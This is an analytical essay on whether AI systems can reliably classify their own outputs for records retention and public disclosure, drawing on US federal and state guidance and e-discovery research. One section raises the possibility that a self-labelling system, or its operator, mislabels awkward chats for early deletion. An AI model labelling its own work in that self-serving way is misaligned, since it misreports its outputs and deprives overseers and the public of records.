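# Can AI systems reliably classify their own outputs for retention and disclosure?

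## The labels, the errors and how they are measured

Records classification means sorting an organisation's documents into categories that determine how long the organisation keeps them and who may see them. Public bodies do this because the law requires it, and companies do it partly because a court or regulator may ask for their documents. Archivists, lawyers or the staff who wrote the documents have traditionally assigned the categories. AI assistants make this harder because every prompt and answer is recorded text, and one official can generate dozens in an afternoon. An AI system could assign the labels instead. *Self-labelling* means that the system that produced an output also assigns its retention, sensitivity or exemption label. *Separate labelling* means that a different model assigns the label, or the same model does so in a fresh context without the original conversation.

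The labels help organisations meet several legal duties. A retention schedule is an approved list of retention classes. Each class sets how long an organisation keeps a type of record and what happens to it afterwards. New Zealand calls the list a disposal authority. US federal agencies draw up their schedules in consultation with the National Archives, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Records*. They may not lawfully destroy a record that no schedule covers. They must treat such a record as permanent until a schedule covers it, according to the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Records Scheduling & Appraisal*.

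A legal hold overrides the retention schedule. Once an organisation expects a lawsuit or an investigation, it must keep all relevant material, including material it could otherwise have deleted the same day.

In a freedom of information request, a member of the public, such as a journalist, asks a public body for records. The body must hand them over unless the law provides a ground for withholding all or part of a record, called an exemption. Litigation discovery is the exchange of evidence between the parties to a lawsuit. Each side searches its files for responsive documents, meaning those that fall within the other side's request, and produces them unless a legal privilege protects them.

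### Three decisions about one chat

Suppose a county official in North Carolina is drafting a policy on which public-housing repairs come first. The official pastes three tenants' complaints into a chat assistant, one of which mentions a child's asthma. The official then asks the assistant to compare two ways of ranking repairs and to write four versions of the policy. The official edits the last version by hand and sends it to the county board.

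Is the chat a record, and in which retention class? Under North Carolina law the first half is easy. The official "made" the prompts and "received" the answers in the course of public business, so both are public records, on the reading in Coates' Canons' *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* (2026), a post on a University of North Carolina blog about local government law. (The US federal test turns more on what an agency does with the material, under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*.)

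The class is harder to assign. North Carolina's schedules classify a record by its substance, not its format. Drafts and working papers can count as transitory, and the county may often destroy them after final approval if nobody needs them to support the reasoning of the official record. The four versions probably qualify, but the comparison of ranking methods may not if the official used it to choose a method. Similarly, Coates' Canons notes that an employee who uses a chatbot to choose between job candidates may have created a personnel record. One chat can therefore contain records of two classes. Its class may also change later, because the rule for drafts depends on an approval that has not happened when the assistant produces the text. Under the state's schedules, staff who are in doubt should keep the record and ask a records analyst, and an automatic labeller needs a similar option.

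A sensitivity label reflects the harm that exposure could do, and organisations use it to decide which colleagues may open a file. The asthma detail would raise the chat's sensitivity label, but a high label does not by itself permit the county to refuse a request. Coates' Canons describes a county manager and a department head who discuss a politically charged funding issue on a video call with transcription on. The discussion is sensitive, but no confidentiality law covers it, so the county may have to release the transcript.

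If somebody asks for the chat, the county decides passage by passage whether it may withhold any of it. In North Carolina, the ground for withholding a passage might be a confidentiality statute, such as the one for social services records, or a category that the law leaves out of its definition of a public record. A federal agency could also invoke the deliberative process privilege, which protects opinions and advice given before a decision. The National Archives warns in its guidance that reference copies may be subject to discovery or freedom of information requests even if they fall outside the legal definition of a record.

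### What a wrong label costs

Wrongful destruction is permanent and may well go unnoticed. If the county deletes the chat too early and a tenant later asks for it, the county's honest reply is that it has no such record. The tenant would get the same reply if the chat had never taken place.

A case from Washington state shows what can be lost this way. In 2025 a reporter asked cities in the state for officials' ChatGPT logs. According to Coates' Canons, one log came from a city employee who was preparing a call for bids on billing software. The employee asked ChatGPT for contract requirements that would "exclude" a particular vendor "without explicitly saying so", and then for requirements that would favour a competitor. Some of ChatGPT's wording appeared in the final call for bids, and the competitor won a five-year contract worth $2.7 million. The log looks like working notes for another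 document, which is close to the definition of a transitory record. If a labeller had put it in that class and software had deleted it once the call for bids was final, the reporter would have had no reason to suspect anything.

Wrongful release is just as hard to undo. A court can order a party to return a privileged document, but the other side has already read it. Unlike the previous error, however, wrongful release leads to complaints. The family whose child's asthma appeared in the local paper will ring the county, and the county will find out which label was wrong. An organisation that adjusts its labeller in response to complaints will therefore tend to guard against this error more than the others.

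Wrongful withholding is reversible for as long as the record exists. A requester who learns that the county has withheld something can appeal, and the county can release it late. But if a label keeps a chat out of the search results, the requester may never learn that it exists and so cannot appeal. The retention period keeps running in the meantime, and the county may destroy the chat before anyone notices that it was withheld.

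Keeping records too long is a less serious error than destroying them too soon, but it uses storage and leaves more data to search and more that could leak. A labeller that marked every chat as permanent would never cause a wrongful destruction but would be useless, so counting only one kind of error is a poor measure of quality.

### Measuring a labeller

If 200 of 10,000 interactions are sensitive, the base rate, which is the share of all interactions that belong to the category, is 2%. A classifier might find 90% of the sensitive interactions and wrongly flag 5% of the rest.

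| | Sensitive | Not sensitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of the sensitive items that the classifier finds: 180 of 200, or 90%.
- **Precision** is the share of the flagged items that really are sensitive: 180 of 670, or 27%.
- **Elusion rate** is the share of the discarded items that the classifier should have caught: 20 of 9,330, or 0.2%.
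- **Accuracy** is the share of all items with the right label: 9,490 of 10,000, or 94.9%.

A program that labelled nothing sensitive would be right 9,800 times. Its 98% accuracy would beat the classifier's, though it would find none of the 200 sensitive outputs. Its elusion rate would be 2%, which also looks good. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) makes this point with a review that finds nothing in a collection where 1% of the documents are responsive. That review has 99% accuracy and 1% elusion. The paper adds that people in the litigation business commonly present a low elusion rate as proof of a good review.

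The low precision comes from the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless items that the classifier wrongly flags, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With *r* at 90% and *f* at 5%, the same classifier has a precision of 82% when the base rate is 20% and 3.5% when the base rate is 0.2%. Precision measured on one archive is therefore a poor guide to precision on another with a different base rate.

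Which measure matters depends on what the label triggers. If a flag sends an item to a human reader, 490 false alarms take some hours to read. If it leads to automatic refusal of a request, those same errors could wrongly withhold 490 items. When the category is "transitory, delete after approval", the wrongly destroyed items are those the labeller put into the category by mistake. These errors lower precision but do not affect recall.

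Losses also compound from one stage to the next. Grossman and Cormack calculate that three successive stages with 70% recall each give an overall recall of 34%. For AI chats the first stage is capture, and Coates' Canons warns that logs from a free chatbot may exist only in a browser cache or in a personal account that the agency cannot easily export. A county that captured 80% of its chats and labelled them with 90% recall would find 72% of the relevant ones.

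### Who decides what the right label is

All these figures depend on an answer key, which in practice is another person's judgement. Overlap measures how much two reviewers agree. It is the number of items both put in a category divided by the number that at least one put there. If the answer key above is treated as a second reviewer, 180 items were flagged by both and 690 by at least one, an overlap of 26%.

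Human reviewers agree with each other more than that, though less than one might expect. According to *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018), if two reviewers each pick 100 documents as relevant, they are unlikely to share more than about 67. Sharing 67 gives an overlap of 50%, because the two picked 133 different documents between them, and a recall of 67% for each reviewer measured against the other. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) compares four studies with lower overlaps: 30%, 49%, 36% and, in its own study, 15%. Assessors in that study worked from very short search queries with no further description and graded each text on a four-point scale, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Retention classes come with written definitions, so records staff may well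 agree more often. Still, a labeller that matches one official 70% of the time could be about as good as a second official.

A second look can correct such disagreement when it comes from a mistake rather than a difference of opinion. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, went back to documents from a public evaluation of search methods in which a senior lawyer had overruled the first reviewer. They judged the senior lawyer clearly right on nearly 90% of the documents and found only about 5% arguable, though they had expected mostly borderline cases. One first reviewer, asked to find documents about the destruction of documents, had passed over an email whose writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. But when Grossman, who had been the senior lawyer for that request, reconsidered ten of her own decisions that Cormack had contradicted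 or found arguable, she repeated her earlier answer without reservation in only five.

An organisation can still rank labellers with an imperfect answer key. Parry and colleagues found that replacing one set of human judgements with another left the overall ranking of search systems stable, although some individual systems dropped substantially. An organisation could therefore compare self-labelling with separate labelling without first settling every doubtful case, provided that the key is independent of both. Grossman and Cormack give a deliberately absurd example of a key that is not independent, in which a copy of the answer key scores 100% against itself but at most about 70% against an independent key. A model that checks its own labels is in nearly the same position. Grossman and Cormack also require the check to be blind, so the person who re-labels a sample must not know the existing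 labels.

Random sampling can easily miss errors in rare categories. Grossman and Cormack calculate that if a random sample of 1,600 discarded items contains no errors, one can conclude with 95% confidence that no more than 0.23% of the discarded items belong in the category. But if 2,000 of ten million interactions were evidence of misconduct, a labeller that missed all 2,000 would still pass that test about 73% of the time, because none of them would be in the sample.

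### What "reliably" has to mean

Whether AI systems can reliably label their own outputs is three separate questions, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on the others.

Tests on emails and other documents written by people provide evidence on whether a machine can apply the category at all. The realistic ceiling for its performance is the level of agreement between two competent people. The results apply only partly to AI chats, because a chat mixes drafts, facts, advice and the user's instructions in a single file.

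**Does a model judge its own output as it judges anyone else's?** One argument for self-labelling is that the system has the whole conversation, and may have seen the housing official say that the comparison settled the choice. But it has also seen any remark by the official that this was just thinking aloud, which amounts to a suggested label. A mistake in the text can also affect the label. A model that wrongly takes a tenant's medical detail to be public will put it in the draft and then mark the draft as harmless. Labelling in a fresh context removes the official's remark, but the same model may still make the same mistake about the tenant. A different model is more likely to avoid it. The direct test is to have a model label the same items twice, presented once as its own work and once as another's, and to score both sets of labels against an independent key.

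**Does the system, or whoever operates it, gain from a wrong label?** The city employee in Washington would have gained from a short retention class. This can matter even if the AI system has no motive of its own, because an operator can write the labelling instructions or set the threshold so that awkward material is classed for early deletion. Average scores are poor at revealing this. The classifier in the example misses 20 of 200 sensitive items, and its recall is 90% whether those 20 are random or the most embarrassing chats. Grossman and Cormack note that most responsive documents in a typical search are similar and may be only marginally important, while a few are different and very important. They consider a review deficient if it systematically misses those few, whatever its recall, and advise examining the missed documents.

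## The 2026 US guidance on when AI material is a federal record

In North Carolina the housing official's chat was a public record as soon as the official typed it. For a US federal employee, whether a chat is a record depends largely on what happens to it afterwards. On 21 August 2026 the National Archives sent federal agencies a memorandum, signed by its acting chief records officer, William Fischer, on how the Federal Records Act applies to AI. The memorandum covers prompts, answers, usage logs, software and training data, but not litigation discovery, privacy or AI governance, so a legal hold can still apply to chats that are not federal records. An official cited in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) said AI had more than 3.4 million users across the government in May.

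### Made or received, and worth preserving

Under the Federal Records Act, information must meet two conditions to be a federal record. The agency must have made or received it under federal law or in the course of public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", for the data it contains or as evidence of what the government did. The National Archives therefore concludes that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record.

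Employees "make" information when they create or record it as part of their official duties, so a typed work prompt should qualify. The National Archives adds that employees often make records when they create something and share it with others. The definition in the binding regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009), does not mention sharing.

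The word "received" is harder to apply. Under the regulation, agency staff receive whatever they accept or collect in the course of their duties, however it reaches them. The National Archives considers AI material received if someone downloads it, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes. In its reading, an agency has not necessarily received information that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains, even if an employee has seen it on screen.

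"Preserved" means filed, stored or systematically kept in some other way. The National Archives gives the example of an agency whose freedom of information staff use AI to search for records. The agency may require staff to keep their prompts in each case file, because it may later have to describe the search in a formal declaration.

"Appropriate for preservation" extends the definition of a federal record to material that an agency should keep but has no procedure for keeping. The Code of Federal Regulations leaves what should be kept to "the judgment of the agency". This is the part of the definition that could make an unsaved chat a federal record.

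### Likely records and likely non-records

The National Archives lists six circumstances for agencies to consider:

- the agency used the material in official business
- it relied on the material in making a decision
- someone circulated the material
- the agency integrated it into its systems
- the agency had control over it
- the agency has to keep it to meet a business or legal obligation.

The list has no weights and no minimum number. The National Archives also gives examples of how the test is likely to come out.

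| Material | Likely a record | Likely not a record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Saved in an agency system, and either circulated or used for official purposes | Kept only for the employee's convenience |
| Answers | Saved in an agency system and used for official business | Never acted on |
| Meeting summaries | Circulated, or serving as the official record of the meeting | Kept for the user's own recollection |
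| Usage logs | Captured and used, for example in an investigation | Kept to refresh the employee's memory, or never acted on |
| Software | Written by or for the agency, or significantly modified | Off-the-shelf products such as ChatGPT |
| Training data | Copies of agency records | Data that the agency must return to a vendor |

In the first four rows the text could be word for word the same in both columns. Only its use differs.

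The exclusion in the software row covers commercial programs such as Gemini and ChatGPT, but an employee's prompts to them go through the same test as any other prompt. Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* reported more broadly that "uses" of these programs are probably not federal records. An AI labeller working from a news summary like this could wrongly apply the exclusion to every chat it saw.

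The Code of Federal Regulations has a separate test for drafts and rough notes. An agency must keep them as records if staff circulated them for official purposes and they contain unique information, such as substantive comments, that helps explain how the agency reached a decision. Forwarding an AI draft without such information to a colleague would therefore not meet this test. A language model may well be able to judge whether a comment is substantive, but it would need information from elsewhere to determine whether staff had circulated the draft.

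Two other provisions matter for any automatic labeller. If an agency cannot clearly tell whether something is a record, it should treat it as one. Calling a document "personal" does not change its status if the agency used it in public business, and the same is presumably true of a label applied by software. A wrong "non-record" label has no legal force, but it may lead the agency to delete the chat.

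### When an agency may destroy the material

An agency may discard non-records without approval, but records need an approved schedule. The National Archives points to two classes of record with short retention periods. A *transitory* record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days, and the agency may destroy it when that need ends. An *intermediary* record is one the agency uses to create another, and the agency may destroy it once the later record exists. Otherwise, the schedule for the resulting document applies. An email written with AI's help falls under the email schedule, for example, and a final report under the schedule for that report.

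The memorandum simplifies the two classes, whose full conditions are in the National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023). Both classes exclude anything the agency needs "to initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". An intermediary record must also exist solely to create another record. The agency must keep it until the final record exists or the agency no longer needs it for business, whichever is later. These conditions still seem to be in force, because the Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), which the department updated in August 2026, follows the 2023 version.

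The missing condition could lead to records being wrongly destroyed. Suppose a manager asks an AI system to compare two formulas for distributing grants, picks one based on the answer, and no longer needs the chat after a month. The chat looks transitory under the memorandum's summary, provided it isn't needed to meet a legal or financial obligation. Under the schedule, it belongs in neither of the short-lived classes because it is evidence of a decision. Whoever sets up a labeller should therefore give it the schedule itself.

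The right class for a record can depend on how someone uses it next, which its full text may not show. In the National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023), a database query for one-time reference is a possible transitory record, while a query used in a later report is an intermediary record. An early draft is not an intermediary record if its comments show how officials reached a decision and the final version omits those comments.

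According to the National Archives, no general schedule covers agencies' AI policies or the datasets they keep solely for training AI. The Archives is considering adding both, but until it does, each agency needs its own schedule for them.

### One prompt with five histories

The National Archives illustrates the test with two scenarios. In one, an employee doing early research for a white paper asks an AI platform a question, with the log switched on in case she wants to look back. The focus of her assignment then changes, and she never uses the answer, shares it or saves it in an agency system. The question and answer are likely non-records.

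In the other example, an agency keeps a log of everything its employees do on its AI platform. The security department suspects one employee of misusing resources, so it captures that person's log for a certain period and investigates. The agency's filing rules place such material in the investigative case file. The log is now a federal record, which it was not when it was only kept on the platform.

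This example combines the two scenarios. Suppose the employee from the white-paper scenario works for a federal housing agency and asks how other countries decide which public-housing repairs come first. The platform returns a page of text. Every row of the table below uses the same prompt and answer and assumes that no legal hold applies.

| What happens next | Likely status | When the agency may destroy it |
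|---|---|---|
| She drops the topic | Non-record | At any time |
| She emails the exchange to her team as background for that week's meeting | Record, probably transitory | When nobody needs it any longer |
| She saves it with her working papers and uses it to write the white paper | Record, probably intermediary | When the paper is final and nobody needs the exchange |
| Her director relies on it to choose a ranking method and files it with the decision | Record | When the schedule for the decision file permits |
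| Six weeks later, the security department captures it for an investigation | Record | When the schedule for the investigative file permits |

If a labeller had marked the exchange "non-record" on the first day, the label would have been correct in the first row's case. In the last row's case, it would have been correct for six weeks and wrong after that, even though the labeller had misread nothing.

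### What a labeller would have to see

When a chat's record status depends on how staff later use it, a better language model cannot determine that status by reading the text more carefully. Suppose 1,000 chats look alike to the labeller and staff later use 50 of them in ways that make them records. Marking them all as non-records gives 95% accuracy but zero recall, while marking them all as records gives 100% recall but 5% precision. Marking some at random still gives 5% precision on average. In general, if a share *p* of indistinguishable chats become records, the best expected accuracy from the text alone is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

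Real chats contain clues about whether someone will use the answer. Someone who asks for "two paragraphs for Friday's decision memo" is more likely to use it than someone who asks an idle question. A label based on such clues is a prediction, so an organisation would have to check it against what people later did with the text.

To replace the forecast with a fact, the labeller would need to learn of several kinds of event:

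- **Someone shares the text.** The email or messaging system usually has a trace, unless the employee reads the answer aloud in a meeting.
- **Someone saves it in an agency system**, or pastes it into another document. Software can detect copied passages but may miss a paraphrase.
- **An official relies on it.** This may leave no trace at all. The official can read the answer, make up their mind and close the window.
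- **The later document becomes final**, or the project ends without one. An intermediary record cannot go before this point.
- **An investigator or auditor captures the log.** The security department may have good reason not to tell the system that the employee uses.
- **A lawsuit or investigation begins**, and with it a legal hold.
- **The agency turns out to need the text for longer than 180 days.**

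Most of these events happen after the conversation has ended, so the AI system that wrote the answer will have no information about them unless someone provides it. Separate labelling on the same day has the same problem. The agency can treat the label made at creation as provisional and check for later events before deleting anything. The same model could do this check in a fresh context, but that would be separate labelling. The original conversation remains useful because it may contain the user's stated purpose, which an email trace would not show.

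Some rules avoid the problem by requiring agencies to keep everything that certain officials write or that a law specifies. For other material, the agency has to choose how long to wait before deleting it, and an event after deletion comes too late to preserve it.

### The same chat under state and local rules

North Carolina's definition has no second condition, so a work chat is a public record whether or not anyone later uses it or thinks it worth preserving. Storage on a vendor's servers probably makes no difference either. Coates' Canons cites a 2023 decision of the state's Court of Appeals, *Gray Media Group v. City of Charlotte*, in which the city argued that it did not possess council members' responses to a survey hosted by the consultancy Ernst & Young. The court held that constructive possession was enough, and the city had it because its contract gave it an immediate right to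 obtain the responses. An AI provider's terms may be less clear, and the courts will probably spend years on the details, according to Coates' Canons. Still, this differs greatly from the federal view that an agency may not have "received" an answer that stays on the vendor's platform.

Washington state also takes the broad view. Washington State Archives' *Are Generative AI Interactions Public Records?* (2024) treats prompts and answers that relate to public business as public records, even if the employee used a personal account. The Indiana Archives and Records Administration's *Artificial Intelligence and Records Management* takes the same position on personal accounts. Washington staff determine the retention class by asking what the interaction is about and why it took place, according to Washington State Archives' *How Long Do Generative AI Records Need to Be Kept?* (2024). An interaction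 that uses AI as a sounding board is transitory, but one that uses it to develop an ordinance is not. The archives call keeping everything "a strategy for chaos" and advise against it.

An automatic labeller is better suited to answering these two questions than to applying the federal test. Users often state the purpose of a chat in the chat, and the system can ask if they don't. But the purpose can still change, such as when someone turns an old brainstorming session into a policy.

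King County, which includes Seattle, shows how a storage setting can act as a retention label. Under King County's *Generative AI* (2026), the county deletes Copilot Chat conversations after 30 days on the assumption that most are transitory. It warns staff that this setting is not the legal retention period. Records from developing a policy must be kept for six years, those from writing interview questions for three, and those from preparing a media release for two, while those from brainstorming and "drafting and editing" need not be kept. Staff must manually copy and file each prompt and answer from chats that need to be kept longer. Exporting to Word instead leaves out the prompts. In practice, every chat is therefore treated as transitory unless an employee files it within 30 days, and a chat that turns out to matter in week six will already have been deleted. Two careful employees might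 also disagree over whether four versions of a repair policy count as developing a policy, which requires six years' retention, or as drafting and editing, which requires none.

Florida's municipal guidance goes the other way. The Florida League of Cities' *Records Retention and Logging Guidelines for AI Use*, which is educational material and not legal advice, describes automatic deletion after 30 days as a problem when the logs are public records. It recommends three categories:

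- Transitory material, such as exploratory queries, which a city deletes when it no longer needs it.
- Working drafts, which a city keeps until it issues the final version.
- Decision-supporting outputs, which stay as long as the records of the decision.

The League advises cities to "save first and sort later" when in doubt. It also suggests that they log whether an answer went into an official document or decision, which one, and who approved it. If staff filled in the log, a labeller with access to it would have information about some later events that are not in the chat.

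The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *Classifying AI-Generated Records* (2024) classifies a record by the function of the final product, as if a person had written it unaided. A press release that an employee drafts with AI and then revises belongs with public relations records. In one example, AI finds patterns in a dataset and an employee writes them up, and the employee's report is classified with reports and studies. The commission gives no separate rule for prompts, and its approach provides no way to classify a chat that never led to a final product.

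The table applies each approach to one chat about ranking housing repairs.

| | Nobody uses the answer | The answer shapes an approved policy |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Likely a non-record, deletable at any time | Likely a record if saved in an agency system. It may go after the final version unless it is evidence of the decision |
| North Carolina | Public record, probably transitory | Public record. It may go after approval unless it is needed to support the policy's reasoning |
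| King County | Public record, deleted after 30 days | Public record, probably six years, if staff copy it out |
| Texas | No clear answer | The policy's own class applies to the policy, with no separate rule for the chat |
| Florida League of Cities | Transitory, deleted when no longer needed | Kept until the final version, or with the decision if it informed one |

In practice, the rules for the unused chat differ less in how long it lasts than in what the public body may do in the meantime. If a North Carolina resident asks for the chat on the tenth day, the county must hand it over unless an exception applies. A federal employee could lawfully have deleted the same chat on the ninth day without consulting any schedule. Retention periods for the used chat vary more, from deletion as soon as the policy is final to six years in King County. A company selling one labeller to all these bodies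 would need a separate set of rules for each.

### Objections to the federal test

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies effectively insulate their decision-making from oversight when they fail to create records of their AI interactions. Marcum (2026), in a post on Mastodon, reads the memorandum as covering prompts only if an agency maintains them on its own systems, and adds that the public does not appear to have had a chance to comment on the policy.

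Transparency advocates had already worried about storage on vendors' systems. In the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024), Enid Zhou, who works at the digital rights group, discussed a clause in a contract between the Department of Homeland Security and OpenAI. Zhou found it unclear whether prompts, outputs or both were records, and asked whether an agency could search the company's storage when it received a freedom of information request. Under the memorandum, information that merely stays with the vendor may not be a federal record, which partly answers these questions.

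The Washington procurement case illustrates the critics' concern. Reporters there obtained thousands of pages of city officials' ChatGPT logs through public records requests, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). If a federal employee asked ChatGPT for terms that would exclude a vendor and pasted the answer into a call for bids, the pasted wording would be in an agency system, but the incriminating prompt might exist only on ChatGPT. In that case, the prompt would not match the National Archives' description of one that is likely to be a record.

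The National Archives does not appear to have replied to these objections publicly, but its memorandum provides grounds for a reply. The employee in this example "made" the prompt and used it for official business, and reliance in decision-making is one of the six circumstances. An agency could decide that such a prompt is appropriate for preservation even though nobody saved it. The National Archives also reminds agencies that their policies must document substantive decisions and allow "proper scrutiny by the Congress". Marcum's reading therefore fits the list of examples better than it fits the statutory definition.

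In practice, though, the agency has "principal responsibility" for the decision, and a narrow reading leaves it with fewer records to keep and search. It could build that reading into an AI labeller with one instruction saying that material must be stored in an agency system to count as a record. The labeller might then follow its instructions and still mark the procurement prompt as a non-record. Telling the labeller to look for reliance instead would require some way to find out what officials had relied on.

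## Sorting records for retention: a Virginia governor's emails and trials in New Zealand

A labeller cannot determine from a chat's text alone how officials will use the chat later. Archivists face less of this difficulty because they usually sort records after the work being documented is over. Several archives have tested how accurately software can do the same sorting. One large test compared software with an archivist in Virginia. Two trials in New Zealand were smaller but used the legal retention classes that public bodies there must apply. In all three, a separate system labelled records that people had created, so the results provide little evidence about how well AI systems can label their own outputs.

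### Three decisions on 401,960 emails

Roger Christman, the senior state records archivist at the Library of Virginia, read 401,960 emails from the administration of Governor Tim Kaine before the library published the open ones in 2014. He made three decisions in sequence:

1. Was the email subject to a legal hold over the shooting at Virginia Tech, a state university? He decided that 20,141 emails were.
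2. Was each of the remaining 381,819 emails an archival record or a non-record? This is a retention decision with only two classes. He considered 146,594 emails archival.
3. Was each archival record restricted or open? This resembles a sensitivity label.

In *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, Cormack and Grossman (2017) tested whether software could have spared Christman much of this reading without making the result worse. They had his decision on every email, so they could simulate the process by supplying his original answer whenever the software picked an email for him to judge.

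### How the software and the archivist shared the work

For each task, the software started from a search query and ranked the emails by how likely they were to belong to the category. It then repeatedly showed the archivist the most likely ones, learned from the archivist's answers and re-ranked the remaining emails.

Many of the emails the software presents at first belong to the category, but few of the later ones do. A graph of emails found against emails read therefore climbs steeply and then flattens after a bend that Cormack and Grossman call the "knee". The software looks for the knee, continues well past it as a precaution, and then stops.

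The software also uses the knee to classify the emails itself, answering yes for every email before it and no for every email after it. If its answer differs from the archivist's, someone judges the email again, and the second judgement stands. Emails that the software never presents stay out of the category. Since no email enters the category without a yes from a person, the method organises human review rather than labelling emails automatically.

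A second experiment shows how much people contribute to the results. Cormack and Grossman ran the same software on a public test collection of 567,528 documents with 49 search topics. Two assessors supplied the answers for each topic, and different assessors had written the answer key.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Documents reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | 57% | 69% | 567,528 |
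| The software's full list | 94% | 6% | 22,911 |
| The software's list, filtered by one person | 55% | 81% | 22,911 |
| The same, with a second judgement on disagreements | 64% | 82% | 23,662 |

The full list has such low precision because the software is designed to continue past the knee. The second judgements added an average of only about 750 documents to the reading and raised recall by nine points.

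The human reviewer's mistakes had little effect on the ranking. On one topic, one assessor would have found 34% of the relevant documents by reading everything and the other would have found 59%, but the software found relevant documents about equally fast whichever of them trained it. Organisations may therefore still be able to train software on old labels that contain many mistakes.

### Less reading, with about the same accuracy

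The researchers needed a better standard for grading the emails than Christman's original decisions. At least two years after his first pass, he reviewed 2,798 of the emails again without seeing his earlier decisions, and he decided differently on 901. Two months later, after reading more than ten thousand emails from another department, he judged those 901 a third time, again blind, and this third decision was final.

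Christman contradicted himself on 901 emails, or 32% of the sample. That rate doesn't apply to the whole collection, because the researchers filled most of the sample with groups of emails chosen to capture disagreement. They corrected for this when they estimated results for all the emails.

| Task | Method | Recall | Precision | Emails reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal hold | By hand | 0.97 | 0.91 | 401,960 |
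| Legal hold | Combined | 0.96 | 0.96 | 40,522 |
| Archival record | By hand | 0.89 | 0.84 | 381,819 |
| Archival record | Combined | 0.90 | 0.89 | 332,410 |
| Restricted | By hand | 0.98 | 0.75 | 146,594 |
| Restricted | Combined | 0.95 | 0.80 | 38,048 |

The combined method's precision was five points higher on every task. These figures come from the paper's tables and conflict with its remark that no difference exceeds 0.5%. Recall fell by one point on average, which was not statistically significant.

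The software saved 90% of the reading for the legal hold, 74% for restricted records and 13% for archival records. The savings differed partly because a person has to confirm every email that goes into a category, and Christman had put 5% of the emails under the legal hold but 38% of the remainder in the archive. Even a perfect ranking would have left well over 100,000 archival emails to read. The software presented more than twice that many, probably because archival emails are worded much like routine ones. An organisation would save the most reading on AI chats if the chats it needed to keep were few and distinctive.

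The better method for restricted records depends on which error is worse. Out of every 1,000 emails that should have been restricted, the combined method would have released 50 and the hand review 20. But a quarter of the emails that Christman restricted by hand should have been open, compared with a fifth of those restricted by the combined method. An archive that worries most about exposing personal details might reasonably prefer the hand review, even though it is slower.

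All these scores are probably somewhat too high. If Christman gave the same answer in his first two reviews, the researchers took it as correct, so a mistake he made twice counts as correct for both methods. He also supplied the training answers, the second opinions and the final key. In the experiment with 49 topics, where different people did these jobs, the combined method had only 64% recall. The topics were also different, so the gap may have several causes.

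The study also measured effort by the number of emails reviewed, not the hours spent, and assumed that Christman would have given the same answers if the software had chosen the order of the emails. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that order can affect judgement. Some studies suggest that reviewers become less likely to call a document relevant when more of the documents they see are relevant.

### The archivist's agreement with himself

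Christman was an experienced archivist applying his own categories to emails he had read before. The table shows the overlap between his first two reviews, and between each review and the software's classification.

| | Legal hold | Archival record | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second reviews | 80.6% | 60.2% | 64.2% |
| Software and first review | 79.1% | 70.2% | 67.9% |
| Software and second review | 79.9% | 62.1% | 55.8% |

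His answers overlap with each other more than most studies report for two different people, including reviewers in litigation. Even so, he gave different answers on the archival question for an estimated 82,000 emails, about a fifth of the total. On the legal hold, he gave different answers for only about 1% of the emails, but the overlap is still no higher than 80.6% because the category is small.

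Many of the disputed emails seem to have been hard to classify. Christman called the third round "a challenging review", and in about 70% of the archival disputes he finally decided the email was not archival. Cormack and Grossman suggest that he may have become more careful, or may have been better informed after reading so many borderline emails. If he was better informed, his standard for an archival record had changed during the work, and earlier labels would no longer match it even if he had made no mistakes.

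The software's overlap with the first review exceeds Christman's own on two tasks, but the software had learned from that review's answers, so its overlap with the second review is a fairer comparison. Against the second review, the software was about as consistent with him as he was with himself on legal holds and archival records. It was eight points less consistent on restricted records, which made sensitivity the task on which his judgement was hardest to reproduce.

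### Grading a labeller against imperfect labels

An organisation that wants to test a labeller will usually compare it with labels its staff assigned earlier. The Virginia results show how misleading this can be. Let *K* be the set of emails that Christman put in a category on his first pass, and *T* the set that truly belongs there. A flawless labeller returns *T*. Its recall, measured against his labels, is

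|*T* ∩ *K*| / |*K*|,

which is the formula for Christman's own precision. In the same way, its measured precision is his recall.

So if the library had graded a flawless labeller against the first pass, its recall would have appeared to be 91% on legal holds, 84% on archival records and 75% on restricted ones. The 25% of restricted emails it seemed to miss would be ones that Christman had restricted by mistake and the labeller had correctly left open. A buyer who required 95% recall would have rejected this labeller on all three tasks, but accepted one that scored 100% by repeating all of Christman's errors.

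Researchers had earlier treated about 65% recall and 65% precision as a practical upper limit for search systems, because that was roughly how well people agreed with one another. Cormack and Grossman argue that this limits the score a system can get against one person's labels, not its real accuracy, and that a system combined with a person can be more accurate than that person alone. They recommend a second look at documents the reviewer may have misjudged, since an apparent machine error may be a document the reviewer missed.

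Before testing any software, a records office could estimate the highest agreement with staff labels it can expect by having staff relabel a few hundred items after some months, without seeing the old labels. If the old and new labels match only about 60% of the time, a difference of a few points between two products means little. The office would still have to look for systematic errors, since a labeller that applies one class wrongly can repeat the mistake in every chat of that type.

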